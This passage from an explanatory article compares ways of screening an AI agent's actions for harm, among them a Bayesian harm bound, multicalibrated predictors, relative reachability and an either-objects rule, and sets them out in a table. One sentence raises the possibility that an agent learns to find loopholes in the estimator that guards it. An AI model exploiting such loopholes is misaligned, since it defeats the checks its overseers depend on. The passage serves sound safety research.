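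The assumption about the true theory is also hard to accept, since no theory that a computer can hold is likely to be exactly right about the world. An example from Bengio and colleagues, restated here for harm, shows what can go wrong. Suppose half of an agent's actions are harmful, and the only theories on the list put the rate at 40% and 60%. Each theory becomes more probable when the outcomes favor it, and which one is ahead keeps changing forever. With κ = 0.01, the 60% theory drops out whenever harmless outcomes outnumber harmful ones by 12 or more. After 1,000 actions, this happens more than a third of the time, and the bound is then 40% even though the true risk is 50%.

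A theory could predict well for years and then go badly wrong at a moment that matters. Taking the most pessimistic estimate is a good defence against such theories, because they cannot lower the bound unless the true theory is missing from the candidates or is no longer credible.

Nobody can yet compute the bound for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for pessimistic theories, but they acknowledge that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the estimates. The theorem would hold only for the exact weights, so the network's approximation would need testing like any other harm predictor.

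### How the approaches compare

| Approach | What it limits | For which actions | Main assumption | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicalibrated predictor | Loss relative to listed heuristics | Averages over listed subclasses | New actions resemble the labelled ones | Weighed against misses when the tests match the costs |
| Relative reachability, attainable utility | Change in the agent's options | Any whose effects can be estimated | Doing nothing is a sound baseline | High if ordinary actions have large effects |
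| Overman and Bayati's method | Long-run average loss | Any sequence | The fallback is harmless and losses are observed | Higher if the overseers cannot pick out harmful actions |
| Either-objects rule | Misses relative to the heuristic | Every proposed action | None | At most the sum of both screens' |
| Bayesian bound | Probability of harm | Every action, at all times | The true theory has enough prior weight | Close to blocking everything when κ is very small |

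Developers can also combine these approaches. A developer who doubts that relative reachability is accurate enough to steer an agent can still use it as the heuristic in an either-objects rule, where a bad estimate either causes a false alarm or leaves the decision to the predictor alone. The Bayesian bound could fill the same role, with κ set by how many false alarms the developer can tolerate. The bound would then lose its guarantee, but the combined screen would still catch everything the predictor alone would catch.
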